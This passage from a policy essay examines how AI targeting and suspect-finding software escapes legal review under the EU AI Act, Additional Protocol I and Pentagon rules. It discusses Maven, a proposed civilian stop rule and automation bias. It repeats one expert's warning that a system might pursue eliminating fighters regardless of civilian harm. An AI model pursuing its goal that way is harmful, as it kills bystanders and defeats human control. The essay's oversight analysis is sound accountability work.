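A police force then has to assess the software's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. It must list the groups likely to be affected, the harms they might suffer, and what it will do if those harms occur. A conscientious assessor would include the suspect's family. But the Act doesn't require anyone to compare the places the software chose with those it rejected, and developers of most police systems certify their own compliance.

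The Act has an exemption for advisory tools. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human's decision. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it wouldn't apply to software that predicts where a particular man will be. Software that scores streets instead of people might not be on the list at all.

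The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force that used a program to find suspects at home would have to assess the risk to their families, but an army using the same program would not. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the duties for high-risk civilian AI, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

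### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts the review itself and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

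Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers software that only recommends targets. On a narrow reading, the software supplies information, as a map or an analyst does, and the bomb is the weapon. On a broader reading, using software to choose targets is a method of warfare. Viveros Álvarez, a member of a UN advisory body on AI, argues that states should review these systems as rigorously as they review weapons. She warns that a system might pursue the goal of eliminating enemy fighters regardless of the harm to civilians. She also doubts that a review would be enough, partly because armies are testing such systems in the field.

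Even under the broader reading, software that sends an alert when a man gets home might pass. Officers could respond by sending soldiers to arrest him or by waiting until he leaves, and both can be lawful. To find the problem, a reviewer would need to know what the army planned to do after an alert, how many targets it expected officers to produce, and how many civilian deaths it would accept.

### Why Article 57 applies to time and place

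The duty of precaution in Article 57 applies to every attack, regardless of what software recommended it. Military lawyers commonly take the choice of "means and methods" to include the timing of an attack, typically giving the example of bombing a factory at night, when the workers have gone home. The duty therefore covers the choice between attacking a man at home at night and attacking him in his car at noon.

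Under Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, a commander who would gain a similar advantage from killing either of two junior fighters must choose the one driving alone over the one having dinner with his family. The United States has disputed that this provision is customary law, which would bind states that have not joined the Protocol.

Unlike a cap on civilian deaths, Article 57 requires such a comparison, because the commander has to ask whether the army could attack the same man somewhere else.

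The weakness lies in the word "feasible". If an army has built software to find men at home but cannot find them elsewhere, a commander may honestly say that no other attack was feasible that night. Someone had already removed the alternatives by choosing what the software should look for.

Article 57 also leaves the judgment to the attacking side. A court might later examine a particular strike, but one strike can't show a pattern of selection.

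### The Pentagon's rules and its civilian-harm staff

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI in national security systems and refers agencies to other policies, including Pentagon Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued that directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 without changing its core, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Under the directive, developers must test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this approval in an urgent case.

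The Pentagon's directive on weapons covers a drone that selects its own targets, but a program that only gives an officer a list of houses is generally not a weapon under the directive. Military targeting software can therefore fall outside both the directive and the civilian memo, which leaves such software to the Pentagon.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The 2023 version still applied that summer. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' use of their own judgment. He also asked whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington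 think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right.

The Pentagon had begun to build up such staff under an action plan it adopted in 2022. They were to study past incidents, advise commanders and include civilians in planning, with support from a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the Trump administration has since tried to close the centre but needs Congress to change the law that requires it. Just Security describes the Pentagon's capacity to reduce civilian harm as already "gutted".

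Without such staff, there may be nobody to compare estimates of civilian harm with what happened. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, raises a different objection to the action plan. He doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful in a war with a power such as China, where the pace and scale would be much greater.

### The argument for speed

The Pentagon made its AI targeting platform, Maven Smart System, a program of record in March 2026, while investigators were still examining the strike on the school in Minab. That status is meant to secure long-term funding.

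In May, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave Congress the military's case for the platform in *Written Statement for the Record*. In earlier wars, analysts spent sixteen-hour days searching drone footage, and expanding an operation meant finding more analysts. In Iran, Maven and a related data platform helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. Stanley says in one place that targeting now takes seconds instead of days, and in another that coordinating it takes hours instead of weeks. The statement presents the number of targets, the speed and the number of users as evidence of success, and doesn't mention civilian casualties.

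Faster attack decisions can protect civilians. An army that can approve an attack in five minutes can strike a man during the ten minutes he drives alone each morning, which is impossible if approval takes an hour. Faster decisions also leave less time for a family to move into a building after someone has estimated how many people are inside. So faster software could make some of the precautions in Article 57 feasible for the first time.

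But it does this only if someone uses the extra speed to look for safer options. If an army ranks strikes by how easily it can find its targets, the same software will help it bomb more homes in a night. Stanley's figures don't show which of these happened in Iran.

### A rule for stopping after civilian deaths

Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend an AI targeting system in comparable missions while independent reviewers examined its data and the approval process. The military would also have to publicly explain the system's role. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies, which sometimes stop releasing new features once a service exceeds an agreed number of failures.

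Minab would presumably have triggered this rule. A hundred strikes that each killed one family might not, if "grave" means many deaths at once. To catch correlated harm, the rule would also need a trigger based on totals, such as the number of bystanders killed per month. Such a trigger would depend on investigators finding the deaths, and the American record suggests they often don't.

Suspension also has risks. Soldiers might go back to slower or less accurate methods, though limiting the suspension to comparable missions reduces this risk. An enemy could invent civilian deaths to get a useful system switched off, but requiring credible evidence makes this harder.

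### When advice becomes a decision

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to CNN. CNN also reported that the law sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the process leading to an attack. The Israeli army calls its software "auxiliary tools", and the Department of Homeland Security stresses that officers review ELITE's leads. In each case a human makes the final choice, and this becomes a reason not to test the software as if it were making decisions.

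Critics usually reply that the human's review is superficial. Viveros Álvarez warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to act on a system's output without checking it thoroughly. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

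Selection for harm to bystanders can occur even if the review is thorough. Suppose software picks 100 family homes from 10,000 possible places and times, and an officer spends a day on each and rejects 90 because the evidence is poor. The remaining ten are still family homes. The officer removed errors from the list but never saw the other 9,900 options, some of which may have had no bystanders present.

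A House committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would address part of this problem. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the bill would require the Pentagon to extend its rules to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including the development of targets. Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, says this would be a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but worries that restrictions might stay in place after the technology improves. Congress was still debating the defense bill in early December.

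An agency can measure whether software materially influences decisions. It could give two groups of officers the same past cases, showing one group the software's list and the other an unranked list of all realistic options. If the first group chose homes for 80 of 100 cases and the second for 30, the list would have changed at least 50 choices. The agency would then have a hard time arguing that it didn't need to test the list because officers made the final decision.
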